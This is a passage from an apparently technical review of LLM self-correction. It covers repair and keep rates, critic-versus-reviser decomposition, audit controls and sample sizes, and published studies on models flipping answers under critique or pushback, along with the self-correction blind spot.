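The limit $L$ equals the break-even accuracy. In the example, each round closes 40% of the remaining gap to 0.75. A model that starts at 0.5 goes to 0.60, 0.66 and 0.70, while one that starts at 0.8 goes to 0.78, 0.77 and 0.76. Starting accuracy affects how many rounds it takes to approach the limit, but not the limit itself. Yang and colleagues checked this by setting Llama3-8B-Instruct's starting accuracy at six levels from 0% to 100%, and accuracy converged to the same value from each.

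The same calculation works for a single question, with $p_0$ as the model's chance of answering that question correctly. In *MarkovScale*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to predict this chance and the two rates from the question. Their system skips revision when the predicted chance of a correct draft exceeds the limit by more than a margin for modelling error. Otherwise it revises until its estimate of that chance passes a target.

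Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*, use a different criterion, which is whether repair is more likely than harm on a given problem. They note that if it is, the answer after many revisions will be correct more than half the time, which is enough for a majority vote over many parallel runs to find the right answer. A single run may still get worse. With a 30% chance of repair and a 10% chance of harm, a model that starts at 80% accuracy drifts down to 75%.

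Voting can succeed even when harm is more likely than repair, because correct runs agree with one another and wrong runs often don't. Suppose each round has a 10% chance of repairing a wrong answer and a 15% chance of spoiling a correct one. In the long run 40% of runs are correct, and if the other 60% split evenly among six wrong answers, the correct answer wins with 40% of the vote against 10% for each of the others. On a yes/no question it would lose, because all the wrong runs would give the same answer. With this method, Liu and colleagues got an 8-billion-parameter model to solve five of nine competition problems that it had failed even with a vote over 128 attempts. One of the five took 80 rounds and about ten million tokens.

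### When constant rates fail

If a model sees only its latest answer, its chance of repairing a given question shouldn't depend on the round. The repair rate across a whole set of questions can still fall, because the easy errors tend to be repaired first. Suppose half the wrong drafts have a 60% chance of repair in each round and the other half have none. The repair rate among answers that are still wrong is then 30% in the first round, 17% in the second and 8% in the third. Ignoring any repaired answers that later rounds spoil, three rounds repair 47 of every 100 wrong drafts, while a constant 30% rate would repair 66.

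The evidence is mixed on whether the share of wrong answers repaired and the share of right answers spoiled stay constant from round to round. Yang and colleagues found both nearly constant over several rounds for Llama3-8B-Instruct. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, the share of wrong answers repaired levelled off at 20% after one round for DeepSeek, but kept rising through the third round for GPT-3.5 (to 68%) and Claude (to 61%). Forecasts of later rounds should therefore be based on measurements of at least the first two.

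Rates measured on one mix of questions also predict accuracy less well on a different mix. Reitich gave one model another model's worked solutions to arithmetic problems of five depths, then used rates pooled across depths to predict accuracy on new problems. The predictions were off by less than one percentage point when the mix of depths stayed the same, but by an average of 7.1 points on sets with a single depth. Estimating the rates separately for each depth cut this error to 3.8 points.

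The number of correct answers a reviser spoils also depends on what it is given to read. Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 of its own short Python programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 when given only the task and the program, and 100 when also given material from a second model. So a keep rate describes a model with a particular prompt, input and set of tasks, and a builder who changes any of these has to measure it again.

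### Separating the critic from the reviser

When the keep rate is low, the formula doesn't show whether the critic objects to too many correct drafts or the reviser believes too many bad objections. To find out, split each rate into steps. For a wrong draft to become correct, the critic has to object, the reviser has to accept the objection, and the new answer has to be right. For a correct draft to become wrong, the critic has to raise a false alarm, the reviser has to accept it, and the change has to do damage:

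$$r = h \cdot a_{\text{sound}} \cdot f \qquad\qquad 1-k = m \cdot a_{\text{unsound}} \cdot d$$

$h$ is the critic's hit rate, the share of wrong drafts it objects to, and $m$ is its false alarm rate. The two values of $a$ are the shares of sound and unsound critiques that the reviser accepts. Of the accepted critiques, $f$ is the share of sound ones that lead to a correct answer, and $d$ is the share of unsound ones that turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The equations assume that the reviser changes a draft only if the critic objects, and that objections to wrong drafts are sound. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) uses a similar identity without the acceptance terms, which account for over-reaction and attachment.

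Suppose 900 of 1,000 drafts are correct. The critic flags 60% of the incorrect drafts and 20% of the correct ones. The reviser accepts 90% of critiques, whether they are valid or false alarms. It fixes the error in half of the cases where it accepts a valid critique, and spoils a correct answer in 60% of the cases where it accepts a false alarm.

| | Wrong drafts | Correct drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 900 |
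| Critic objects | 60 | 180 |
| Reviser accepts | 54 | 162 |
| Outcome | 27 repaired | 97 spoiled |

Accuracy falls by 7.0 points. The critic is three times as likely to object to a wrong draft as to a correct one, yet three quarters of its objections are false alarms, because far more drafts are correct than wrong. If the reviser accepted only 15% of the unsound critiques and still 90% of the sound ones, it would spoil 16 drafts and accuracy would rise by 1.1 points.

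Even if the critic caught every error, the reviser would repair 45 drafts and accuracy would still fall by 5.2 points. Breaking even with the same reviser would require cutting the critic's false alarm rate from 20% to under 6%.

Making the reviser less likely to accept critiques of any kind doesn't help either. If it accepts 15% of all critiques, sound and unsound alike, it repairs 4 or 5 drafts, spoils 16, and loses 1.2 points. Whenever the two acceptance rates are equal, the net change is proportional to them, so raising or lowering both together can change the size of the loss but can't turn it into a gain.

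*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) classifies every objection in a real pipeline this way. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 52 of 100 olympiad problems. As its own critic, it objected to 41 of the 48 wrong drafts and 18 of the 52 correct ones. It changed its answer after 32 of the 41 sound objections and repaired 9 drafts. It also changed its answer after 3 of the 18 false alarms and spoiled all 3 drafts. A critic from another model family, gpt-oss-20b, caught fewer errors (27) but raised only one false alarm, and the reviser repaired 12 drafts and spoiled none.

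Tanveer attributes the small amount of damage from self-review to inertia, since the reviser ignored 15 of its own 18 false alarms. General inertia can't fully explain this, because the same reviser changed its answer after 78% of the objections to wrong drafts. Perhaps it could tell sound objections from unsound ones. Or it may have reworked each problem and arrived at the same answer more often when that answer was correct. Counting changed answers can't distinguish between these explanations. It also misses cases where a reviser accepts a critique and rewrites the argument but reaches the same answer.

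Evaluations should separately measure how often the reviser acts on sound critiques, because a precise critic is useless if the reviser ignores it. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) compared two multi-agent systems for mathematics. In the first, a dedicated reviewer was right in 88% of its objections, but only 9% of its useful critiques affected the next answer. In the second, agents discussed the problem as peers. They were right in 72% of their objections, 74% of their useful critiques affected the next answer, and the system repaired more errors.

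A model can act on a sound critique and still give a wrong answer. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), ten command-line agents repaired an average of 49% of the errors they had correctly detected, with a range from 24% to 76%. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that after a model detected a real error, its replacement answer was wrong more than half the time in every group with enough cases to judge.

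### Controls for an audit

A model can have a low keep rate after criticism even if the criticism did no harm. If it answers a question correctly in 60% of attempts, simply trying again would replace 40% of its correct drafts with wrong answers, on average. An audit therefore needs to compare several conditions, all starting from the same stored drafts.

| Condition | What the model receives | What the condition measures |
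|---|---|---|
| Neutral second request | The question and its draft | Flips without any criticism |
| Empty objection | A statement that the draft is wrong, without reasons | The effect of disagreement alone |
| Sound critique, for wrong drafts | An accurate account of the error | Repair when the critic is right |
| Unsound critique, for correct drafts | A plausible account of an error that isn't there | Damage when the critic is wrong |
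| Resampling or voting | The question only, for fresh attempts | What the same compute achieves without criticism |

The empty objection should go to both correct and wrong drafts. The sound and unsound critiques should match in length, tone and confidence, or the reviser may respond to style. Neither critique should include a final answer, or the audit would partly measure copying. The builder also needs to run the real critic, since its hit and false alarm rates determine how often each kind of critique occurs in practice.

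It is hard to write a neutral request. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, first asked models to agree or disagree with an earlier rating of a film review. When they instead asked models to revise only if they found a specific error, the models changed far fewer ratings and lost less accuracy, though they still lost some. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gave 11 models five revision instructions for the same drafts on yes/no reading questions. Average accuracy fell with all five instructions, and it fell least with the neutral one.

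An objection that gives no reason can show whether the content of a critique matters. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), GPT-5.2 abandoned 20% of its correct answers after a bare "Are you sure?". The paper attributed such flips to the cue that the earlier answer was wrong, because critiques of the reasoning without that cue caused none in either of the two models tested. However, it tested only 20 correct answers per model, and zero flips out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

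Whether a critic is worth using depends on how it compares with resampling. A pipeline with one draft, one critique and one revision makes three calls to a model, so a fair comparison is a vote over three independent drafts, or over however many drafts use the same number of tokens. On multiple-choice mathematics, Tao and colleagues found that self-revision was no better than generating the answer afresh for any of five models, and slightly worse for one. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) combines the two approaches by revising many drafts in parallel and counting useful and harmful flips in the winning vote after each round. Its rates are shares of all questions, so they aren't directly comparable with keep and repair rates, which are shares of the correct and wrong drafts respectively.

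The software that reads the answers can also distort the counts. Zhang found that OLMo-3-7B had 533 correct answers both before and after revision, with no flips in either direction. The program had recorded a decision to keep the draft in 432 cases where the model hadn't stated one. In Tanveer's experiment, 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews were unreadable and counted as approvals, so the critic's true hit rate may have been higher than measured. An audit should report such cases separately.

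### Chance and sampling error

Suppose a model with accuracy $p$ changes a share $s$ of its answers to two-option questions, regardless of whether they are correct. Harmful flips then make up $ps$ of all answers and useful flips make up $(1-p)s$, so the harmful share of flips is $p$. If the model is 80% accurate, 80% of its flips will be harmful even though it flips at random, so that figure doesn't by itself show that the model gives in to bad arguments.

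With more options, random flipping does even worse, because it can replace one wrong answer with another. On a four-option question, a model that rules out its wrong draft and guesses evenly among the rest will be right a third of the time. Tao and colleagues compared models with this baseline after telling them only that their answer was incorrect. DeepSeek-R1 (41%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (37%) beat it, GPT-4o matched it, and Mistral-Large and Llama-3.1-405B scored about 17%. A score that low could mean that a model keeps its original answer or switches to another plausible but wrong option, so the audit should also count unchanged answers.

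If a model answers 800 of 1,000 two-option questions correctly, and a critique step then repairs 40 wrong answers and spoils 60 correct ones, accuracy falls by 2 points. Yet only 60% of the changes are harmful, compared with the 80% expected if the step changed answers at random. The step repairs 20% of the wrong answers and spoils 7.5% of the correct ones, so the reviser does distinguish between them. But with 80% initial accuracy and the same spoil rate, it would have to repair 30% of the wrong answers to break even.

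The uncertainty in the net change depends on the flips, because questions whose outcome stays the same contribute nothing to it. With $b$ useful flips, $c$ harmful flips and $n$ questions, the standard error is

$$\frac{\sqrt{\,b + c - (b-c)^2/n\,}}{n}$$

which is 1.0 point here. The 95% interval runs from about −4 points to just below zero. An exact McNemar test, which computes how often a fair coin would split 100 flips at least as unevenly as 60 to 40, gives a p-value of 0.057. This result is suggestive but doesn't settle whether the step does harm. An analyst who treated the scores before and after as two separate samples would get a standard error of 1.8 points and see even less.

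The same test explains why Tanveer could draw a conclusion about one critic but not the other. Twelve repairs and no spoiled answers give a p-value of 0.0005, while self-review's nine repairs and three spoiled answers give 0.146. A sample of 100 problems was too small to tell whether self-review helps, so the result doesn't show that it is useless.

Audits need many questions to detect small effects. If a tenth of the answers change between right and wrong, an audit needs about 7,800 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a net change of one percentage point in accuracy. The repair rate is especially hard to measure for strong models because they make few errors. At 95% accuracy, 1,000 questions yield 50 wrong first answers, so a measured repair rate of 20% has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points.

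A builder can solve this by collecting extra wrong drafts, measuring the two rates separately, and putting them into the formula with the model's real accuracy. The extra drafts should be the model's own errors on the same kind of question, because planted mistakes may be easier to spot. Drafts from the same question aren't independent, so the analyst should compute the interval by resampling whole questions.

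## Asking a model to criticise and revise its own answer

Self-critique needs only one model and a few prompts, so developers often try it first. In *Self-Refine* (2023), an early and influential version, each step has its own prompt, and the model repeats the critique and revision until it meets a stopping condition. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a fixed number of rounds and a levelling-off in output quality as examples of stopping conditions.

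### Choices in the procedure

A critique prompt can presume an error, as the common prompt "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer" does. Under the critic prompt in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), the model must not assume that the answer is right or wrong, and should flag an error only if it can identify a specific one. Otherwise it should write "No errors found", and the draft is kept. The critic also must not supply a new answer, so the reviser gets reasons to check but no alternative answer to copy.

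The builder also decides whether the critic gets outside information, such as test results for a program or search results for a factual claim. Researchers call self-correction *intrinsic* when the model has only the question and its own draft.

Finally, the procedure needs a way to decide when to stop revising. Differences in this choice account for much of the disagreement in the early literature.

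### The early gains and what was wrong with them

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, re-examined the reported gains from several methods. In two of them, the program compared each answer with the correct one and stopped as soon as they matched. Correct drafts were therefore never revised, so the keep rate was 100% and accuracy couldn't fall.

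The table shows their results on school arithmetic and commonsense questions, as the percentage of correct answers. In the last two columns, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

| Model and task | First answer | Stopping when correct | One round, no answer key | Two rounds, no answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, arithmetic | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, commonsense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
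| GPT-4, arithmetic | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, commonsense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

Nearly all of the apparent self-correction, a rise from 75.8% to 89.7%, could have come from using the answer key to identify wrong drafts. The commonsense questions have five options, so a program that knew which drafts were wrong and picked a different option at random, twice if necessary, would reach 87.9%.

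Other comparisons used too weak a prompt for the first answer. In one *Self-Refine* task, the model had to write text using 20 to 30 given words, and the share of those words it used rose from 44% to 67% after self-critique. But the first prompt didn't clearly require all the words, and the feedback prompt had the model identify the missing ones. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 used 81.8% of the words in its first answer, and self-critique lowered that to 75.1%.

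The remaining problem was the amount of computation required. In a debate method, three copies of a model read one another's answers and revised their own. With nine responses in total, this method scored 83.0% on arithmetic, while a majority vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%.

The paper's title is stronger than some of its results. GPT-4 Turbo answered 91.5% of 200 arithmetic problems correctly at first, and 91.0%, one problem fewer, after two rounds with the mildest of three critique prompts. Llama 2 fell from 62.0% to between 30.5% and 41.5%, depending on the prompt. These figures are good evidence that self-critique could greatly reduce the accuracy of some 2023 models, but weaker evidence that the harm was unavoidable. Huang and colleagues also limit their claim to reasoning. They accept that a model may be able to judge whether its answer is inappropriate or badly styled,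 even if it can't find an error in its own logic.

### What a bare challenge does

*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) tested how models respond when a user challenges their answer without giving a written critique. In its FlipFlop experiment, a model answered a classification question and then received one of five short challenges from a simulated user. Across ten models, seven tasks and 67,640 conversations, on average models changed 46% of their answers and their accuracy fell by 17 percentage points.

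The wording of the challenge mattered a great deal. Scores fell by 8.1 points after "Are you sure?" and by 22.9 after "I don't think so, are you sure?" In the second version, the simulated user asserted that the answer was wrong, whether or not it was. The models always produced their most likely next word, so asking the original question again would have given the same draft. The changes in answer therefore came from the challenge, not from random sampling.

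Every model flipped a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. GPT-4, for example, flipped 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. A reviser with no ability to tell which answers were bad would show the same pattern, so the gap alone does not show that the models could partly do so. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each easy question correctly and a 30% chance on each hard one, with equal numbers of both. Its accuracy is 60%. If it discards every draft and answers afresh, it will correct 37.5% of its wrong drafts but spoil only 25% of its right ones, because most of the right ones were on easy questions. Its accuracy will stay at 60%.

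In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Pawitan and Holmes (2024) gave three models a gentler prompt, "Please think again carefully". On two-choice questions about causation and formal logic, first answers were right 62% to 70% of the time. When Mistral Large 2 changed an answer, the new one was right only 36% and 32% of the time on the two tasks. About two thirds of its changes therefore replaced a right answer with a wrong one, roughly what random flipping would produce given the accuracy of the first answers. GPT-4o lost no accuracy and changed 18% of its answers on the logic task, where the original GPT-4 had changed 83%. The tendency to change answers can evidently differ sharply between versions of a model from the same company.

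### The same methods on different tasks

The larger comparisons of 2025 found both gains and losses. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced CorrectBench, which applies a range of correction methods to seven sets of questions. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over several models.

| Method | HotpotQA | Commonsense | GPQA | GSM8K | AQUA | MATH |
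|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCI | −1.1 | −3.7 | +1.4 | +0.5 | +5.9 | −0.2 |
| CoVe | +2.3 | −1.4 | +18.9 | +5.8 | +9.9 | +4.2 |
| Self-Refine | +4.7 | +1.1 | +22.1 | +5.3 | +8.2 | +6.7 |
| Reflexion, no tools | −11.2 | −16.1 | +0.7 | −18.8 | −12.9 | −10.1 |
| Reflexion, with tools | +7.2 | +2.3 | +8.3 | +3.4 | +7.0 | +6.2 |
| RARR | +4.7 | +0.6 | +18.3 | +2.5 | +5.6 | +7.7 |

HotpotQA questions require combining facts from different sources, GPQA contains very hard science questions, and the last three columns cover mathematics. RCI uses the prompt that tells the model to find problems. CoVe has the model write short questions to check its draft, answer them separately, and then revise the draft. RARR searches for evidence. Reflexion has the model diagnose why its last attempt failed and try again.

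Revising its own answers can also help a single model on some tasks and hurt it on others. DeepSeek-V3's average score across the intrinsic methods rose slightly on commonsense, GPQA and MATH and fell slightly on the other datasets.

Reflexion's large losses without tools may come from its prompt, which includes the sentence "You were unsuccessful in answering the question". That sentence is true if an answer key triggered the prompt and false if the draft was correct. Tie and colleagues instead attribute the losses to the missing tools and say that weaker models got stuck. An example run in their paper ends with a message that the answer is correct, so at least some Reflexion runs appear to have had the same access to the answer key that Huang and colleagues objected to.

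The GPQA gains also need caution, because the average first answer scored 18.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing among the usual four options. Something other than scientific mistakes probably lowered the scores, perhaps unreadable answers, and a second pass can fix such a problem without any real criticism. CorrectBench compares the methods with a plain prompt and a step-by-step prompt, but not with a vote over several drafts.

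Its most useful numbers for a builder are the repair and harm rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A builder can combine them with that model's first-answer accuracy to calculate the net change in accuracy each method should produce, if the rates and accuracies come from the same mix of questions.

| Task | First accuracy | CoVe: repaired / spoiled | CoVe: net change | RARR: repaired / spoiled | RARR: net change |
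|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 32.3% | 31.6% / 8.1% | +18.8 | 30.7% / 5.5% | +19.0 |
| AQUA | 81.3% | 36.0% / 8.0% | +0.2 | 49.3% / 4.3% | +5.7 |
| HotpotQA | 88.3% | 52.1% / 6.7% | +0.2 | 51.3% / 4.5% | +2.0 |

Tie and colleagues fairly describe the repair rates as high and the harm rates as low. But on AQUA and HotpotQA, CoVe would have barely improved Claude's accuracy, which was already close to the level at which revision spoils as many answers as it repairs. On HotpotQA, RARR repaired no more errors than CoVe, and its advantage came entirely from spoiling fewer correct answers. Outside evidence can help by giving a reviser reason to leave a draft alone.

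### Free-form answers, multiple choice and repeated rounds

*Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models revise their answers differently when they can write freely than when they can only switch between four fixed options. Six models answered the same questions in both formats. One set of questions asked what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and the other was built around popular misconceptions. For five rounds, the models were told only to review their previous responses and answer again.

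Rahmani and colleagues report that, when revising free-form answers, the model often corrected wrong answers in the first rounds, but later more often replaced correct answers with wrong ones as it drifted from the question. In multiple choice, it rarely made either kind of change. They conclude that free-form revision is adaptable but unstable, while multiple-choice revision is stable but less able to correct mistakes.

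Their accuracy figures support this only in part. Averaging the six models' scores with the plain prompt gives:

| Questions and format | Draft | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns, free-form | 21.3 | 22.2 | 23.3 | 22.5 | 22.8 | 21.7 |
| Pronouns, multiple choice | 36.5 | 35.3 | 38.2 | 37.4 | 37.5 | 38.2 |
| Misconceptions, free-form | 73.3 | 71.6 | 72.5 | 72.3 | 72.5 | 72.6 |
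| Misconceptions, multiple choice | 57.5 | 59.5 | 61.2 | 62.3 | 61.2 | 61.9 |

Accuracy on the free-form pronoun questions does rise for two rounds and then slips back, but accuracy on the free-form misconception questions falls in the first round, when revision was supposed to help most. The biggest improvement is in multiple choice, the format that was supposed to improve little. The increments between scores imply about 120 pronoun questions and 95 misconception questions, so differences of a point or two mean little for any one model.

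One of their examples compares the two formats. Asked which church all Mexicans belong to, Llama 3.1 8B first answered the Roman Catholic Church. In free-form, it withdrew this answer in the first round. In multiple choice, it moved from one wrong option to another, kept that one for three more rounds, and chose the right option in the fifth. Many pipelines would stop after two rounds, when the multiple-choice answer was still wrong.

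### How much of the gain comes from the critic

*Refining Over Resampling* comes closer to measuring the effect of the critique alone. Its method starts with eight drafts of each mathematics problem and puts every draft through four rounds. In each round, the model extends or rewrites its reasoning, criticises the result and then corrects it. A majority vote over the eight final answers then selects one. In an ablation (a rerun with one component removed), the correction step received the reasoning without any critique. The middle column below gives those results.

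| Model and problem set | Vote over 8 drafts | Revision, no critic | Revision with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 29.4 | 55.6 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Olympiad | 12.5 | 23.0 | 24.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, AMC | 17.5 | 27.5 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 79.0 | 80.4 | 81.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Olympiad | 39.5 | 44.9 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AMC | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.5 |

The critic improved scores in all six rows, but revision alone produced most of the improvement over voting in each one. On MATH, the small model gained 26.2 points from revision alone and 2.4 more from the critic. Some of the gain from revision may come from finishing incomplete drafts, since each round begins by extending the earlier reasoning. The AMC scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which implies 40 problems, so the critic's gain for the larger model there amounts to one problem.

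Neither comparison holds compute constant. The full method makes 104 calls to the model for each problem, against 72 without the critic and 8 for the vote. The paper acknowledges that it has not tested voting with the same compute. It argues that more drafts would soon stop helping, since on one set of competition problems 32 drafts contained only about 2.5 distinct lines of reasoning on average. This gives a reason to expect voting to level off, but doesn't show at what point.

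In the paper's counts of how majority answers changed, the corrector kept fixing wrong answers through the rounds, and changes from right to wrong stayed limited. Single drafts fared worse, and in some models and rounds the corrector made more right answers wrong than it fixed. Voting hid much of this damage. In one geometry problem, a draft was correct after the second and third rounds and wrong after the fourth, but five of the other seven drafts ended on the right answer and outvoted it. If a builder copies the critique loop but leaves out the vote, such errors could reach the final answer.

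Counting correct answers can miss errors that a revision adds to a proof. This happened with another draft of the same problem, which the paper presents as a success. The draft already had the right answer, 28°. In the second round the critic objected and proposed the equation 124° + x + 90° = 180°, which would make the angle negative. The corrector then rebuilt the proof on the false claim that the angles at B and C are equal. The triangle has AB = BC, so the equal angles are those at A and C. The new proof still ended at 28°, so every count records a correct answer kept, even though the revision made the draft worse for a pipeline that checks proofs.

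### Models that check themselves before answering

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer, and often stop to check it, so a separate critique might repeat work already done. Tie and colleagues reach this conclusion from DeepSeek-V3, whose accuracy started high and barely changed. DeepSeek-V3 is an awkward test case because its developers transferred reasoning skills to it from another model, but most people would not class it as a reasoning model. QwQ-32B, which is a reasoning model, started with low accuracy and improved on most of the tasks.

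The study of free-form and multiple-choice answers included one small reasoning model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters. With the plain prompt, its accuracy on misconceptions rose over five rounds from 72.6% to 78.9% for free-form answers and from 52.6% to 60.0% for multiple choice. Each gain amounts to six or seven questions, so this is only weak evidence that such models can still gain from review.

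In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted an arithmetic mistake, such as 3 + 4 = 6, at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. In one case the error carried through to a conclusion of $20, but the model then gave the correct final answer, $18, without mentioning any mistake. Three DeepSeek-R1 models recovered silently like this on 55% to 78% of school arithmetic problems and openly corrected the error on fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected the error openly more often (42.7%) than it recovered silently (20.1%).

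Phan and colleagues found that recovery persisted on newly made problems, which suggests that the models had not simply memorised the answers. It also persisted when the researchers hid the question and left only the corrupted working, which suggests that the models were not simply ignoring the working and solving the problem again. The researchers also found a direction in the models' internal activations that distinguished recovery from ordinary answering, and pushing the activations along it made the models better at finding errors.

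The ability almost vanished with mistakes the models had made themselves. The paper reports recovery in at most 1.9% of ordinary arithmetic problems, but that is a share of all problems, most of which had nothing to recover from. Among the problems where the working ended in a wrong conclusion, the final answer was right in about 5% to 11%. The gap from the inserted errors is still wide. Part of it must be selection, because a natural error that survives to the end of the working is one that the model's own checks have already missed. An obvious slip planted by someone else has not been through that filter. (Whether models are specifically blind to errors they see as their own is a separate matter, which the next section takes up.)

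After a silent recovery, a critic that reads the working can correctly object to the sum 3 + 4 = 6 even though the final answer doesn't depend on it, and a reviser that over-reacts may then change a correct answer. In other cases the working is right but the final answer is wrong. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) proposes a way to measure this in reasoning models under repeated pushback. The measure is the share of right-to-wrong flips in which the working still reached the correct conclusion at the moment of the flip. A high share would mean that the pushback had mostly changed the model's answers and not its reasoning. Pipelines that store the working can compute the share from their logs.

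None of these studies counts flips in the strongest models of late 2026. The nearest evidence comes from two small samples in the previous section, one of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reviewing its own olympiad solutions and one of GPT-5.2 responding to a bare "Are you sure?". Zhang notes that the high break-even requirement for accurate models matters especially for reasoning models, which already get most questions right.

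### When a self-critique adds information

A model can correct its answer even when its critique is wrong. In an example from Huang and colleagues, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags for each of 16 invited guests, because a quarter won't come, and each bag costs $2. In its first answer, GPT-3.5 subtracted the four absent guests and then also multiplied by 0.75, which accounted for the absences twice and gave $18. Its critique wrongly identified the 0.75 figure, which comes from the question, as the mistake. When the model redid the calculation, it accounted for the absences only once and got the right answer, $24. The critique had not identified the real error, and a fresh attempt might have done just as well.

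The critique itself helps only if it adds something the draft lacked. A failed test or a retrieved document does this. A model working alone can sometimes do it by checking its answer in a different way from how it solved the problem, for example by substituting its solution into the original equation. CoVe's separate questions are meant to do this, but they don't always succeed. In one CorrectBench example, the problem states that a cake costs 6 euros, the checking question is whether the cake really costs 6 euros, and the model replies that it can't verify this without more context. The exchange used tokens but gave the reviser nothing to use.

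Self-critique can also improve an answer when the first prompt omitted a requirement or demanded an answer with little reasoning. A better first prompt may produce the same gains with less compute and without the risk that revision makes a correct draft wrong. If a pipeline does as well with the critique deleted, or with the same compute used for a vote among several answers, the critique is only giving the model another attempt at the question.

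## How apparent authorship changes a model's review of a draft

When a model reviews its own draft, the developer can leave the draft in the model's turn and ask for a review in the next message, or copy it into a user message, where it looks like text from someone else. Models often find fewer faults in the same draft when it is in their own turn.

### Planted errors in the model's own turn

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted identical errors in one of two places. In some trials, the error was in the model's own unfinished reply, which the model then continued. In others, it was in the user's message, after the question, and the model wrote a new reply. In one example, the question was 1 + 1 and the planted answer was 3. The model stopped writing when the 3 was in its own reply, but explained that the answer is 2 when the 3 was in the user's message.

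A model that corrects the user's error evidently knows enough to correct its own. Tsui therefore defined the *self-correction blind spot* as the share of this ability that disappears when the error moves into the model's turn:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's turn}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

On school arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B scored 65.2% when the error was in the user's message and 1.9% when it was in the model's own turn. This relative drop, called the blind spot, was 97%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without reasoning training and three sets of questions. Because it is a ratio, it can be large even when the absolute drop is modest. On harder mathematics, the same Llama model scored 18.1% and 2.0%, a blind spot of 89% but a difference of only 16 percentage points.

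The table gives the average accuracy of the 14 models, in percent.

| Where the error stands | Trivial questions | School arithmetic | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own turn | 49.9 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| Own turn, followed by "But" | 92.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Own turn, followed by "Wait" | 95.7 | 79.6 | 50.4 |
| User's message | 91.0 | 88.1 | 62.0 |

On trivial questions, five models corrected more than 80% of the errors in their own turn and five corrected fewer than 15%, a split that the average does not show.

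Adding "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3%, to about 7%. This suggests that the blind spot may have little to do with authorship. When the error was in the model's own turn, nobody had asked the model to check anything, and a reply that ends in an answer looks finished. A user who sends a question with a wrong answer attached is more obviously inviting a correction. The blind spot therefore measures how rarely a model corrects an error unprompted, and it may be much smaller in a pipeline that explicitly asks for a critique.

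Every item in the benchmark also contains an error, so the scores measure how well a model fixes errors and can't show how many correct drafts it would keep. "Wait" hints that something is wrong, much as "Are you sure?" does. Before adding "Wait" to every draft, a developer would have to find out how many correct answers it leads the model to make wrong.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In four common datasets for training chat models, the typical example contains no words that mark a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples written by reasoning models cut its blind spot by 76%. Its accuracy on arithmetic errors in its own turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, but its accuracy on errors in the user's message fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which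 also shrinks the measured blind spot. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, which fits the finding by Phan and colleagues that they often recover from inserted arithmetic errors.

The conversational role itself seems to matter. Tsui compared a model's internal activations when the same error appeared in the user's message and in the model's own reply, and found a consistent difference. Pushing the activations towards the user-message state raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on arithmetic errors in its own turn from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random push of the same size had no effect. "Wait" hardly moved the activations in that direction, so it must work in some other way. The experiment still can't separate role from position, because an error in the user's message always comes before a new turn, while an error in the model's reply comes in the middle of one. Tsui therefore makes claims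 about conversational role and not about authorship.

The effect is much smaller for mistakes that models made themselves. Small Llama and Qwen models fixed 4.3% to 10.8% of their own uncorrected errors when those errors appeared in a user's message. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors the models could have caught. But the comparison score is necessarily zero, because the test includes only errors the models had not corrected. A fresh attempt at the same questions might have got a similar share right.

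### A proposed mathematical explanation

In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) try to derive the blind spot from how a model generates text. They represent an error as a small disturbance in the model's internal state and multiply together the effects of all later steps on it. The spectral radius $\rho$ of the resulting matrix (the size of its largest eigenvalue) determines whether disturbances fade or persist when the matrix is applied repeatedly. They state that the blind spot occurs exactly when $\rho \geq 1$, because the error then persists and makes its own continuation look right.

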